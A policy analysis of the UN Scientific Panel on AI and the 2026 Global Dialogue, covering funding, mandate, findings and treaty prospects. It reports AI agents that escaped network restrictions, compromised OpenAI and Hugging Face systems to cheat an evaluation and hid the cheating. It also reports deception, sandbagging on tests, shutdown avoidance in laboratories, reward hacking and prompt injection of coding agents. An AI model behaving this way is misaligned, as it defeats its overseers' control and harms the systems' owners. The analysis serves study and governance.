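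At the February press conference, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of the South African Broadcasting Corporation asked Guterres how "a system that has no money" could support the Panel, since the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", because the purpose was of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules. Asked why he thought the United States would pay, he answered that "obligations are obligations". That is legally correct, but it doesn't show that the United States will pay.

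The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks four donors for outside funding and acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Neither the United States nor China is among the donors it thanks. Spain had also offered to host the first meeting in person, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

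Paragraph 11 requires donations to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The Preliminary Report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate cash from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues criticise this and propose pooled contributions, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. They say they have no evidence of capture. (Dignum sat on the Advisory Body, and the outlet that published their article has itself received Omidyar money.) Paragraph 11 also encourages the private sector to give, with no exception for companies whose models the Panel assesses. In 2025, the Global Solutions Initiative asked for clear criteria for vetting donors to the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

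That office's role is contentious. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments were unwilling to place the secretariat there. They wanted to draw on many UN agencies, partly because the agencies compete for mandates and donations. In practice Amandeep Gill, who heads the office, coordinates the secretariat. The Preliminary Report credits eight of his staff, three of them for communications and two for fundraising and logistics. Another three people, from the UN University, helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN. The drafting staff answer to the Panel on substance, which gives the Panel some protection from the office. These twenty people are a respectable team for summarising research, if they can give it enough time, but they would be a very small one for testing frontier models, even if the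 Panel had permission to do so.

### The review clause

Paragraph 12 adds almost nothing legally, because the Assembly can amend or end bodies it has created at any time by passing a new resolution. In practice, the paragraph means that governments will expect the subject to come up when the Compact is reviewed in the Assembly's eighty-second session.

If the Assembly does nothing, both bodies will continue, but some of the arrangements in the resolution will expire. Paragraph 6 names host events only for the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues. The Panel's members will serve until February 2029, and the resolution has no clause on reappointing them or calling for new candidates. The two bodies will therefore need a further decision, which governments could use to extend or cut their powers.

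### A price worth paying, or a way to avoid limits?

One explanation for these weak mandates is that nothing stronger could have passed without a vote. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and so adopted a "vague resolution out of political expediency". He spoke in those talks for a bloc that wanted governments to have more say over the Panel, so he has some reason to find the result weak. But the United States' later conduct supports his account. Less than six months after letting the resolution through, it objected to the Panel's appointment and declared that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as AP (2026) reported. Since it objected even to a panel of forty scientists, it is unlikely that it would have let through a body with inspectors.

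On this account, the mandates can grow. Their vagueness lets the Panel choose its own methods, and the Global Solutions Initiative calls the resolution "scaffolding" for governments to build on.

A less hopeful reading is that governments meant to keep limits off the agenda. Parts of the adopted text fit that reading. The scientists may not make recommendations, the diplomats have no standing task of negotiating, and military systems are excluded. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the plan for a separate resolution on AI governance, which governments dropped, had been contentious.

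But if governments had planned to keep limits off the agenda, they would surely have kept frontier AI off it too, and they did not. Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that its mandate was "intentionally broad" and ran from frontier systems to effects already under way, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Preliminary Report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence. The published drafts also contained no limits for governments to remove. The first explanation therefore fits the evidence better, though some delegations may well have welcomed the effect.

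Without a new Assembly vote, the Panel can publish a brief on frontier risks, estimate what a cap would cover and adopt rules on conflicts of interest. The Co-Chairs can also make frontier AI a main topic of the Dialogue, and governments can name it among their common understandings. The Assembly would have to adopt a new resolution before the Panel could recommend policies, run its own tests or study military systems. Even then, a company would not have to hand over a model for testing unless a government with authority over the company required it.

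## What has the Scientific Panel found, and how far can its findings be relied on?

Under these rules the Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026 and a first thematic brief, on AI agents, on 21 September. The report is a broad survey that forty people wrote in about three months. The brief is a study of a single incident. It is more useful to a government considering limits, but also easier to dispute.

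### Who the members are and how they work

The forty members came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. They hold 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that the 2025 resolution allows, and eight members come from African countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes itself as gender balanced, with expertise ranging from core technical research to infrastructure, policy and ethics.

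Because the panel covers subjects as varied as child safety, farming and chip supply chains, presumably only a minority of its members do research on keeping control of advanced AI. On that subject the others have to rely on their colleagues, including Bengio, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and who campaigns publicly about the dangers. That is no reason to doubt what he writes, but forty signatures on a sentence about loss of control are weaker evidence than if each member had judged the question independently.

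The members elected Bengio and Ressa as Co-Chairs. They adopted the Preliminary Report by "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. The report does not record who disagreed with what, so readers cannot tell which sentences all forty members supported and which ones many only tolerated.

The Panel worked fast. A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the General Assembly held a briefing on it as early as 19 June. The Co-Chairs presented the finished report by video link at a United Nations press conference on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened, which left diplomats little time to read it. The haste shows in places. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", while the body of the report gives roughly 60% of employment in the United States and compares it with 1940. No conclusion about limits depends on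 this slip, but it appears in the part of the report that ministers are likely to read.

The report has 386 numbered references and no section on method, so members do not explain how they searched for studies or decided which to trust. Many of the references are preprints, which other scientists have not yet formally reviewed, and some are posts by the companies whose systems the Panel assesses. The case study on cybersecurity, for instance, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Much of that account rests on Anthropic's own publications. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplies some support from outside the company: its monthly security fixes went from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models to look for flaws. (The Panel calls this a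 1,000% surge, though its own numbers imply at least 1,300%.)

### The July findings that bear on limits

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorted its findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
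- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Much of the Panel's report has little to do with frontier AI. One passage describes a machine translation error in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such material gives governments without an AI industry a reason to read the report, which is useful in a forum of 193 states.

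The Panel did not rate its confidence in its findings, so readers have to judge how reliable they are from the wording and the references. The IPCC, by contrast, attaches ratings such as "high confidence" to its main findings.

| Finding | How firmly the Panel puts it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete longer and longer tasks | As the result of "one study" | Timed tests, mostly of software work |
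| No reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous AI | Flatly | The absence of a proven method, and cases of AI systems breaking instructions |
| AI models can deceive people | As "increasingly observed in practice" | Mainly a 2024 survey of examples |
| The United States has 75% of large-scale AI computing power and China 15% | "According to recent estimates" | One dataset of known computing clusters |
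| AI lowers the expertise needed to make biological weapons | As a trend whose real extent is "poorly understood" | Studies that do not settle how large the risk is |
| Clear evidence may arrive too late to act on | As something that "might" happen | An argument about timing, with no measurement |
| Weak risk management may lead to catastrophe | As a possibility, with no probability | Inference from the findings on capability and control |

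The Panel is also supposed to document disagreement. It does this well on employment, where it reports both a relative fall of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI and Danish data showing effects close to zero. There is a comparable dispute over loss of control, but the July text does not set it out.

#### How fast agents are improving

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Panel's main measure of progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's staff take tasks of known difficulty, measured by how long a human expert needs for them, and find the length of task that an agent can complete about half the time. That length has been doubling every four to seven months. If *d* is the doubling time in months, then

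growth in one year = 2^(12/*d*).

If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it increases about 3.3-fold in a year, or eightfold if it doubles every four months. By the time the next annual report appears, the agents in use may therefore be several times more capable than those described in the last one.

Scores on standard tests have climbed too. The best result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. But the Panel warns that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that success on them may not carry over to similar questions. The METR figures cover software tasks, so they are weak evidence of ability in other areas, such as laboratory work. On a benchmark for AI research engineering, agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did less well on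 eight-hour tasks. Panel members treat these results as a minimum for current ability because models have improved since.

There is little serious doubt that AI capabilities are advancing. This makes it hard to write a fixed capability threshold into a treaty, because ratification alone often takes longer than a year and the threshold could be outdated before the treaty takes effect.

#### Whether safeguards and tests work

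Developers set their own risk thresholds. Several have held back models that exceeded them, but no outsider verifies the thresholds, and government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. It also cites a study in which attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

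The findings on deception matter most for a duty to test models before release. The Panel defines a system as deceptive if it systematically misleads people about its knowledge, plans or capabilities, whether or not it has a mind. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A model that both misleads people and recognises tests could pass a test of dangerous abilities by performing badly on purpose. In July there was little evidence of deception in ordinary use. According to the executive summary, the cases of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown occurred in laboratories, and the paragraph on deception cites only the 2024 survey.

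The remedies the Panel reviews would change what a testing duty has to contain. One is to train a classifier, a simpler second program, on a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them access to the model's internal workings, so a treaty that let them only type questions into the finished product would rule the method out. Another is to keep monitoring a model after release, but this works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

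#### Who has the computing power

The shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China leave 10% for the rest of the world. They cover only the 500 largest known computing clusters in 2025, so they omit any cluster that its owner has kept secret. In one chart caption, the Panel drops this qualification and writes of "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity", which the data do not establish. The shares also go by location, so an American company's data centre in the Gulf would count towards the 10%, even though the US government may have more influence over it than the host government.

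Other measures show a similar concentration. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the chips and Nvidia in the United States designs them, and each has at least 80% of the world market for its step.

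A cap on training computation that bound only the United States and China would therefore cover about 90% of the known large-scale capacity. It could be enforced through the companies in the supply chain, since a developer that cannot buy advanced chips will struggle to exceed a cap. Both conclusions would hold even if the percentages were substantially wrong.

#### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel calls this an evidence dilemma and considers it "serious but not insurmountable". The dilemma is a good reason to prepare early, for example by funding independent evaluators or agreeing in advance what a government would do after a given kind of incident. It does not by itself justify a cap or a ban today, because acting too soon also has drawbacks, such as blocking useful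 medical research. Weighing the risk of acting too late against the risk of acting too soon is a political choice, which the Panel's members leave to governments.

### Why there are no recommendations

The 2025 resolution forbids the Panel to prescribe policy. The members also say that staying scientific should make their findings comparable across regions and "resilient to political cycles". In the launch statement, Bengio described the task as helping policymakers understand AI systems so that they can act effectively.

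This is a good reason, because a finding that no reliable method of control exists is harder for a hostile government to dismiss if it comes without a demand.

The members did not keep strictly to it, though. They write that agentic AI "demands action" and that international coordination on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom between companies and countries. They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and frontier developers, and describe the AI summits and other venues as partial and ad hoc. The panel is itself a UN body, so it is not the most neutral judge of where those talks should happen. Ressa went further in the launch statement and called the risks "to our species" too high. But the report does not recommend a ban, a cap or a compulsory test.

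### The September brief on AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, drawing on disclosures by both companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research. The Panel has no powers of investigation, so it could check the companies' accounts only against METR's work and the wider research.

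In its central argument, the Panel distinguishes ordinary error from misalignment, in which a system's actions work together towards a goal its users did not intend. An AI system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more capable, but a passage from the brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that a misaligned system may get worse because better planning helps it pursue the wrong goal. The Panel considers the OpenAI agents misaligned. They set out to cheat on an evaluation, broke into real systems to do so, and tried to hide the cheating.

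Training can produce this unintentionally. Developers reward an agent for high scores, and the agent may learn to score well without doing the intended task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that together could cost people control of an AI system. It has to have a goal they did not intend, be capable enough to act on that goal, and run in an environment that does not stop it. These conditions are a useful way to sort possible limits. A cap on training computation acts on capability, and security rules for testing act on the environment. The goal is the hardest to regulate, because nobody can yet guarantee that training will give an agent the right one.

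The brief differs from the July report in several ways. Its main evidence comes from a real system rather than a laboratory. It acknowledges that experts disagree about the worst outcomes, with some finding human extinction plausible and others thinking it highly unlikely. It gives a usable definition of loss of control, which is when people can no longer count on being able to "direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts on its own. It also shows that the Panel can react to events, since the topics the members listed in July for coming briefs included the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but not AI agents.

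The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It says only that stopping these agents does not prove that people will be able to stop more capable ones. The press release goes further with its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one company's failure, even with other research pointing the same way.

The members also published the text as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders gathered in New York. Oweke's warning that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports applies here. The timing was good for attracting attention, but a government that dislikes the conclusions can fairly point out that the editing wasn't finished.

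### Misalignment or misbehaviour?

Tucker and Dignum had already argued in July that the Panel had not established its independence. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the substance of the brief. They argue that OpenAI's system did what its developers had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly, they see harmful shortcuts as the logical result. They would call that a failure of security and oversight, and they think the word "misalignment" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

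This dispute is partly about words, since a system that pursues the target it was given instead of what its developers wanted is close to what AI researchers call misaligned. The Panel also accepts much of the point about blame. According to the press release, the "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to deliberate corporate choices about training and deployment.

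The disagreement is over whether a careful company would have had the same problem. If not, enforcing existing duties of care might be enough, and governments would have little need for new limits on frontier AI. But if current training methods produce agents that evade their instructions even at well-run companies, rules must also cover training or capabilities. The OpenAI incident cannot settle this because it involved both poor security and badly directed agents. Bengio points out that misaligned goals have been observed in other cases too. Tucker and colleagues also see a pattern across the leading companies, but they attribute it to repeated testing failures, which competitors then advertise to make their own models look powerful.

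The critics prefer liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. The brief does discuss liability and insurance, but it notes the difficulty of deciding who caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and what happens when a loss is too large for one firm to cover. The last difficulty is a serious problem for the critics' position, because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one. This is a standard argument for rules that apply before harm occurs. Liability would still help with smaller incidents, and governments could combine it with such rules.

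Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case against how the Panel reads the agents' written messages. The brief has a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, yet it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. A model's text may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the Panel's own July report had stressed the need to check whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. But Tucker and colleagues go too far when they treat it as well known that such systems have no intentions. Negotiators need to know that the agents got past network restrictions and tried to hide their cheating, and researchers can establish both without settling whether the agents had intentions.

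#### The definition of AI

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related complaint about the July report. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of designers or of where objectives come from. By contrast, the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the second. Salvaggio fears that policies built on a definition like the Panel's will also overlook designers and the source of a system's objectives.

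He is right about the sentence, but his criticism applies less to the rest of the report. He quotes a passage that names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, and elsewhere the members write that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". He also sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the definition, but this is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which the OECD removed the human-defined objectives before the Panel existed. The omission would matter if diplomats copied the definition into a treaty, because it might make it less clear who has to comply. They could avoid this by defining "developer" separately.

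These criticisms, and the questions about donors and members' employers, mostly do not make the findings unreliable, because the facts that matter for limits come from named outside sources that anyone can check. The Panel includes members from large American technology firms but still published a brief so damaging to an American AI company. This is slight evidence against capture by industry, though it will not persuade critics who think that frightening stories help to sell AI. The Panel's choice of topics and its judgement about what one incident implies deserve more caution, because undeclared interests could influence them without anyone noticing.

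### How the International AI Safety Report differs

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The report's organisers took inspiration from the IPCC, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*.

| | The Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
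| Who commissioned it | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 | States at the Bletchley Park summit, in 2023 |
| Subject | All non-military AI, with its opportunities | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them |
| Chair | Bengio and Ressa | Bengio |
| Where governments discuss it | The Dialogue | The summit series, among other places |

The Safety Report has a narrower subject, closer to frontier AI. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), ministers and experts discussed the 2026 edition at the New Delhi summit in February, where Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty and named the rise of autonomous agents as a notable change since 2025. Less than five months later, the Panel called agentic AI a "governance step change".

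The two reports have the same chair, and Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, contributed to both. The Panel's Preliminary Report cites the 2026 Safety Report at least six times. The Safety Report is the Panel's source for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government therefore should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

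The Panel's contribution is mainly political. Governments that were not invited to the summits behind the Safety Report can dismiss it on those grounds, but every member state had a vote on the Panel's members. That helps if a treaty needs many parties. The Safety Report is probably the better starting point for the technical detail of a limit, and the Panel can continue to borrow from it.

### What a treaty negotiator could use

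The Panel's two texts provide parts of the case for the three kinds of limit that governments might consider, but very little that would help in drafting them.

| Limit | What the Panel supplies | What negotiators would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to design pathogens | Studies suggesting that AI lowers the expertise required | An estimate of how far it does, and a way to detect offences |
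| A cap on training computation | The location of known clusters and the narrow points in the chip supply chain | A number, a method of counting, and data on secret and military clusters |
| A test before release | Reasons why a model may mislead its testers, and the kind of access that testers need | An agreed test, a pass mark and somebody with the right to run it |

The largest gap is the lack of recommended thresholds. The July report describes thresholds that developers set for themselves but does not compare them or propose an alternative. A government that accepted both texts in full would know that control is unreliable, but not at what level of capability a developer should stop. This gap is due partly to the Panel's mandate and partly to a lack of knowledge. If researchers cannot estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, they cannot easily work out how much a given cap would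 reduce the danger.

The Panel also offers no tests of compliance. It says that verifying that an AI system works as intended is an open challenge. Negotiators would also need a way to verify that states keep their promises, and the figures on computing power are the only real starting point for that. Negotiators of a treaty on pathogens would face a further gap in the evidence, because the Panel's members treat the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as outside their mandate.

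The brief does point to one obligation, reporting serious incidents, that requires neither a capability threshold nor a finished science of control. The members observe that AI failures can cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern. Aviation has relied on incident reports for decades. A duty to share such reports would not itself impose limits on AI, but it would supply some of the evidence needed to set a threshold, and governments could agree to it while still disagreeing about the risk of extinction.

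The next annual report is due in time for the May 2027 Dialogue, and the Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments that want limits could ask the Panel to compare candidate thresholds by assessing which existing models each would have covered, how developers might avoid it and how soon it would need revising.

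## What did the first Global Dialogue achieve?

The Panel presented its July report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting produced no negotiated text, and the 2025 resolution did not require one. But dozens of governments said publicly what they want from AI governance. Before that, outsiders mostly had to infer these positions from drafts. Many speakers wanted independent testing and shared reports of AI failures. Very few asked for binding rules, and the United States said that only voluntary cooperation between governments and companies could keep up with the technology.

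### Preparation and programme

The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent 248 days preparing, according to Tammsaar in the United Nations' press briefing transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters: opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights. A United Nations page on the preparations shows that the safety cluster combined two themes the General Assembly had listed separately: safe and trustworthy AI, and the compatibility of governance approaches. As a result, people who came to discuss safety spent much of their time on how countries' rules could fit together.

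The Panel had one hour on the United Nations programme to present its report. The four clusters met two at a time, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between safety and human rights on the second morning. Government speeches filled much of the remaining time. The last round ended with an apology to the countries that had not yet spoken.

### Who came

The United Nations reports 163 national delegations, but other accounts give higher numbers. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports over 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, and Brookings says all 193 member states attended. The EU's figure may come from registrations or an early count, since speakers in Geneva were already citing 170. Brookings probably confused the countries that could attend with those that did.

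Counts of participants also differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers, while the EU gives over 4,200. Although the meeting was large by either count, 30 member states did not attend.

The President of Iceland spoke, as did ministers from Germany, India, Pakistan, Rwanda and many other countries. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. That is a low rank for the country with most of the world's large-scale computing power. The EU also sent an official rather than a politician, though, choosing Roberto Viola of the European Commission.

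### What the consultation can and cannot show

The Co-Chairs collected over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

This ranking fits what developing countries bargained for in 2025. It may discourage anyone who wants limits, because only governments can conclude a treaty and their first priority is something else. But the ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone holds these priorities. A government that puts skills first and safety second might still sign a ban on using AI to design pathogens. The submissions also came only from those who chose to write. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, report for the Global Network Initiative that over half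 of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. Because the ranking is broken down only by type of participant, it also can't show what the few governments with frontier developers would accept.

"Safety" is also a very broad word. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, told the meeting that people associate it with catastrophic risk, when the most widespread harm is already happening through faked images and voices. He wants labels that show where a picture came from, and tools to detect fakes. If he ranked safety first, that would not mean he supports a cap on training computation. The consultation is therefore weak evidence for or against demand for limits on frontier AI. It does suggest that most governments would expect help with skills and computing power in return for accepting limits.

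### The session on safety

The safety session lasted nearly three hours. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a minister from Costa Rica, chaired it with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* is a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so some words may be wrong. Speakers had about three minutes each. Halfway through, the organisers asked everyone to find a stranger, spend four minutes agreeing on one priority for the chairs, and later write it on a Post-it note. The exercise was a good way to collect ideas but was far from a negotiation.

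Ten governments spoke from the floor. At least six others on the speakers' list, including Austria, Botswana and Iran, did not speak when the chairs called them. Neither the United States nor China spoke in this session. No government took up the Panel's offer to accept new tasks.

#### Binding rules and red lines

Bangladesh was the only one of the ten to ask for new binding rules. Its delegate wanted a framework that combines "binding legal obligations with ethical standards" and rests on independent evidence. The delegate also wanted innovation-friendly regulation, and did not say which systems the obligations should cover. Lithuania praised an existing treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but that convention addresses human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the capabilities of frontier models.

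Other participants went further than most governments. An academic from the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence called for a new international instrument with legally binding minimum standards for every country. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the authority that supervises the EU institutions' own use of AI, pointed to civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and in New York. He wanted governments to agree on some basic safety and ethical rules for AI and apply them everywhere. Aviation shows how much common rules can achieve, but airlines have a strong reason to accept them, since a plane that fails the standard cannot land abroad. An AI developer can sell widely at home, or use a model internally, without anyone else's approval.

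Only one speaker, from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, used the phrase "red lines". The speaker wanted governments to develop red lines with everyone involved but didn't suggest any specific ones. The speaker also proposed that safety standards rise with an agent's level of autonomy, similar to the car industry's scale for self-driving, which runs from level 0 to level 5. A treaty could attach duties to the levels of such a scale, but someone would still have to decide how to measure the autonomy of a program that its users can reconfigure.

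A Panel member who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave the most precise description of a limit. Listing principles already found in existing or proposed laws, she said that nobody should be allowed to deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government. That is close to the duty to test before release, though each government would set its own threshold. Her remark shows that Panel members can still say in person what their report leaves out.

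#### Testing and incident reports

There was much more support for measures that would make limits possible later.

| Speaker | What the speaker asked for or pointed out |
|---|---|
| France | Joint work on independent evaluation of AI models before release, and a leading part for UN organisations in drafting safety standards |
| Latvia | Independent testing of high-risk uses throughout their life, and compatible incident reports |
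| Costa Rica | Shared terms, risk categories and incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue, leading towards mutual recognition of tests |
| United Arab Emirates | No legal duty to report failures across borders exists, so one country's lesson may never reach regulators elsewhere |
| United Kingdom | Common testing methods, through a network of government institutes that it chairs |
| Centre for Responsible AI (India) | Structured incident reports, with responsibilities shared between those who build and those who use a system |

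France's position came closest to one of the binding limits described earlier, a test before release. Its delegate noted that companies were already withdrawing models they judged too dangerous, but did not say who should run the tests or what should happen to a model that failed.

Even recognising one another's tests is difficult. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to follow many countries' rules, said that "transparency" under an international standard means that a developer can explain how a model reaches its results, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the developer can produce evidence such as system logs. His company tried to get an AI model to match up the different rules and found that it had to compare them requirement by requirement. Two countries could therefore both promise to test for transparency but test different things.

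Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and studies bias in AI, warned that some benchmarks that experts regarded as the gold standard contained so few people from the global majority, often under 5%, that progress on them was misleading. She also wanted incident reports to record who was harmed, as well as which model caused the harm, because otherwise nobody can compensate the victims later.

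#### The case against a single rulebook

Nobody in the session argued against testing, but several speakers resisted uniform rules. Australia's delegate called a one-size-fits-all approach ineffective and wanted new work to build on existing standards. Brazil's delegate defended states' right to adopt their own regulations. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said the aim was not to "harmonize AI governance into a single model". He described the UN's usual way of making agreements as a product of the 1950s that works well in some fields, and called AI "a different beast". This suggests that the UN's own staff are not laying the groundwork for a treaty.

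Pakistan objected for a different reason. Its delegate feared that the rules of a few states would become binding on the many, and wanted safety norms developed under the UN, with all nations as equals. Because this complaint is about who writes the rules, Pakistan could come to support rules it helped write. Ethiopia did not rule out a global law either, saying that compatibility was "not only about creating a single global AI law".

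These objections are much stronger against a global AI code than against a narrow limit. A ban on designing pathogens with AI could exist alongside 193 different national laws on everything else. The objections apply more strongly to a cap on training computation, because it needs one number that applies everywhere.

### What ministers said in the main hall

The bluntest opposition to binding limits came from the United States. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, another automatic transcript, Strickland said that industry knows the state of AI development and government does not. She concluded that voluntary cooperation between them was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new dangers without stifling innovation. Companies do know more, but that is also a reason to make them disclose what they know, because a voluntary arrangement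 depends on the goodwill of the company with the most to hide. The rest of her speech was about adoption and sharing American technology with partner countries.

Bahrain was the only country in that session to present a global treaty as a project under way. Its minister said it was leading "exploratory work for initiating a study" for a global AI treaty initiative, together with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. That wording suggests the study had not yet begun. The minister also wanted the initiative to respect national policy priorities. Mali's minister asked for an international framework with clear rules, but he was mainly concerned with each country's control over its own data.

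Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said that governments expect a poor country to meet the same standards as everyone else without the same means, which leaves it to accept unacceptable risks or fall behind. This is a serious argument about rules for using AI in hospitals or schools, where a small administration has to check compliance, but it has little force against limits on frontier developers, because Malawi has none to inspect. Few speakers distinguished between these two kinds of rules, so a general reluctance to take on the burden of compliance may look like opposition to limits that would require very little of most of these countries.

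António Guterres addressed frontier AI more directly than most ministers did. Finlay recalled that Guterres used his opening speech to call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Brookings recounts that he also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Iraq's minister wanted AI kept out of warfare. The exclusion of military uses evidently did not stop speakers from raising the subject, but it left them no way to pursue it there.

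Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, argued at the press briefing that countries need not wait until all 193 UN member states agree. She gave the example of Grok, a chatbot that could undress women in photographs. By her account, the feature disappeared very soon after India made clear that it would not tolerate such a feature in its market. A country with a large market can thus impose a limit on its own. This approach works best for features that companies sell to the public, and a country the size of Malawi would find it hard to make the same threat.

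### The Co-Chairs' summary

When a reporter asked whether the meeting would end in a joint statement, López pointed to the Co-Chairs' summary and to a new AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations list their projects. UN agencies extended a catalogue of more than 1,000 AI projects to help countries find training. Baerbock expected governments to set up the proposed global fund for AI by the next Dialogue but could not give an amount. The hub, catalogue and fund all respond to the demand for capacity.

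The Co-Chairs had published their summary by early September. The UN Innovation Network gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh it against the risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
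- Governments and others must protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so cooperation should make different approaches inclusive and compatible.

None of the four points of convergence mentions frontier AI, binding rules or a treaty. This shows that the chairs saw no agreement on these subjects, but participants may still have raised them, since a summary can include proposals that did not win agreement.

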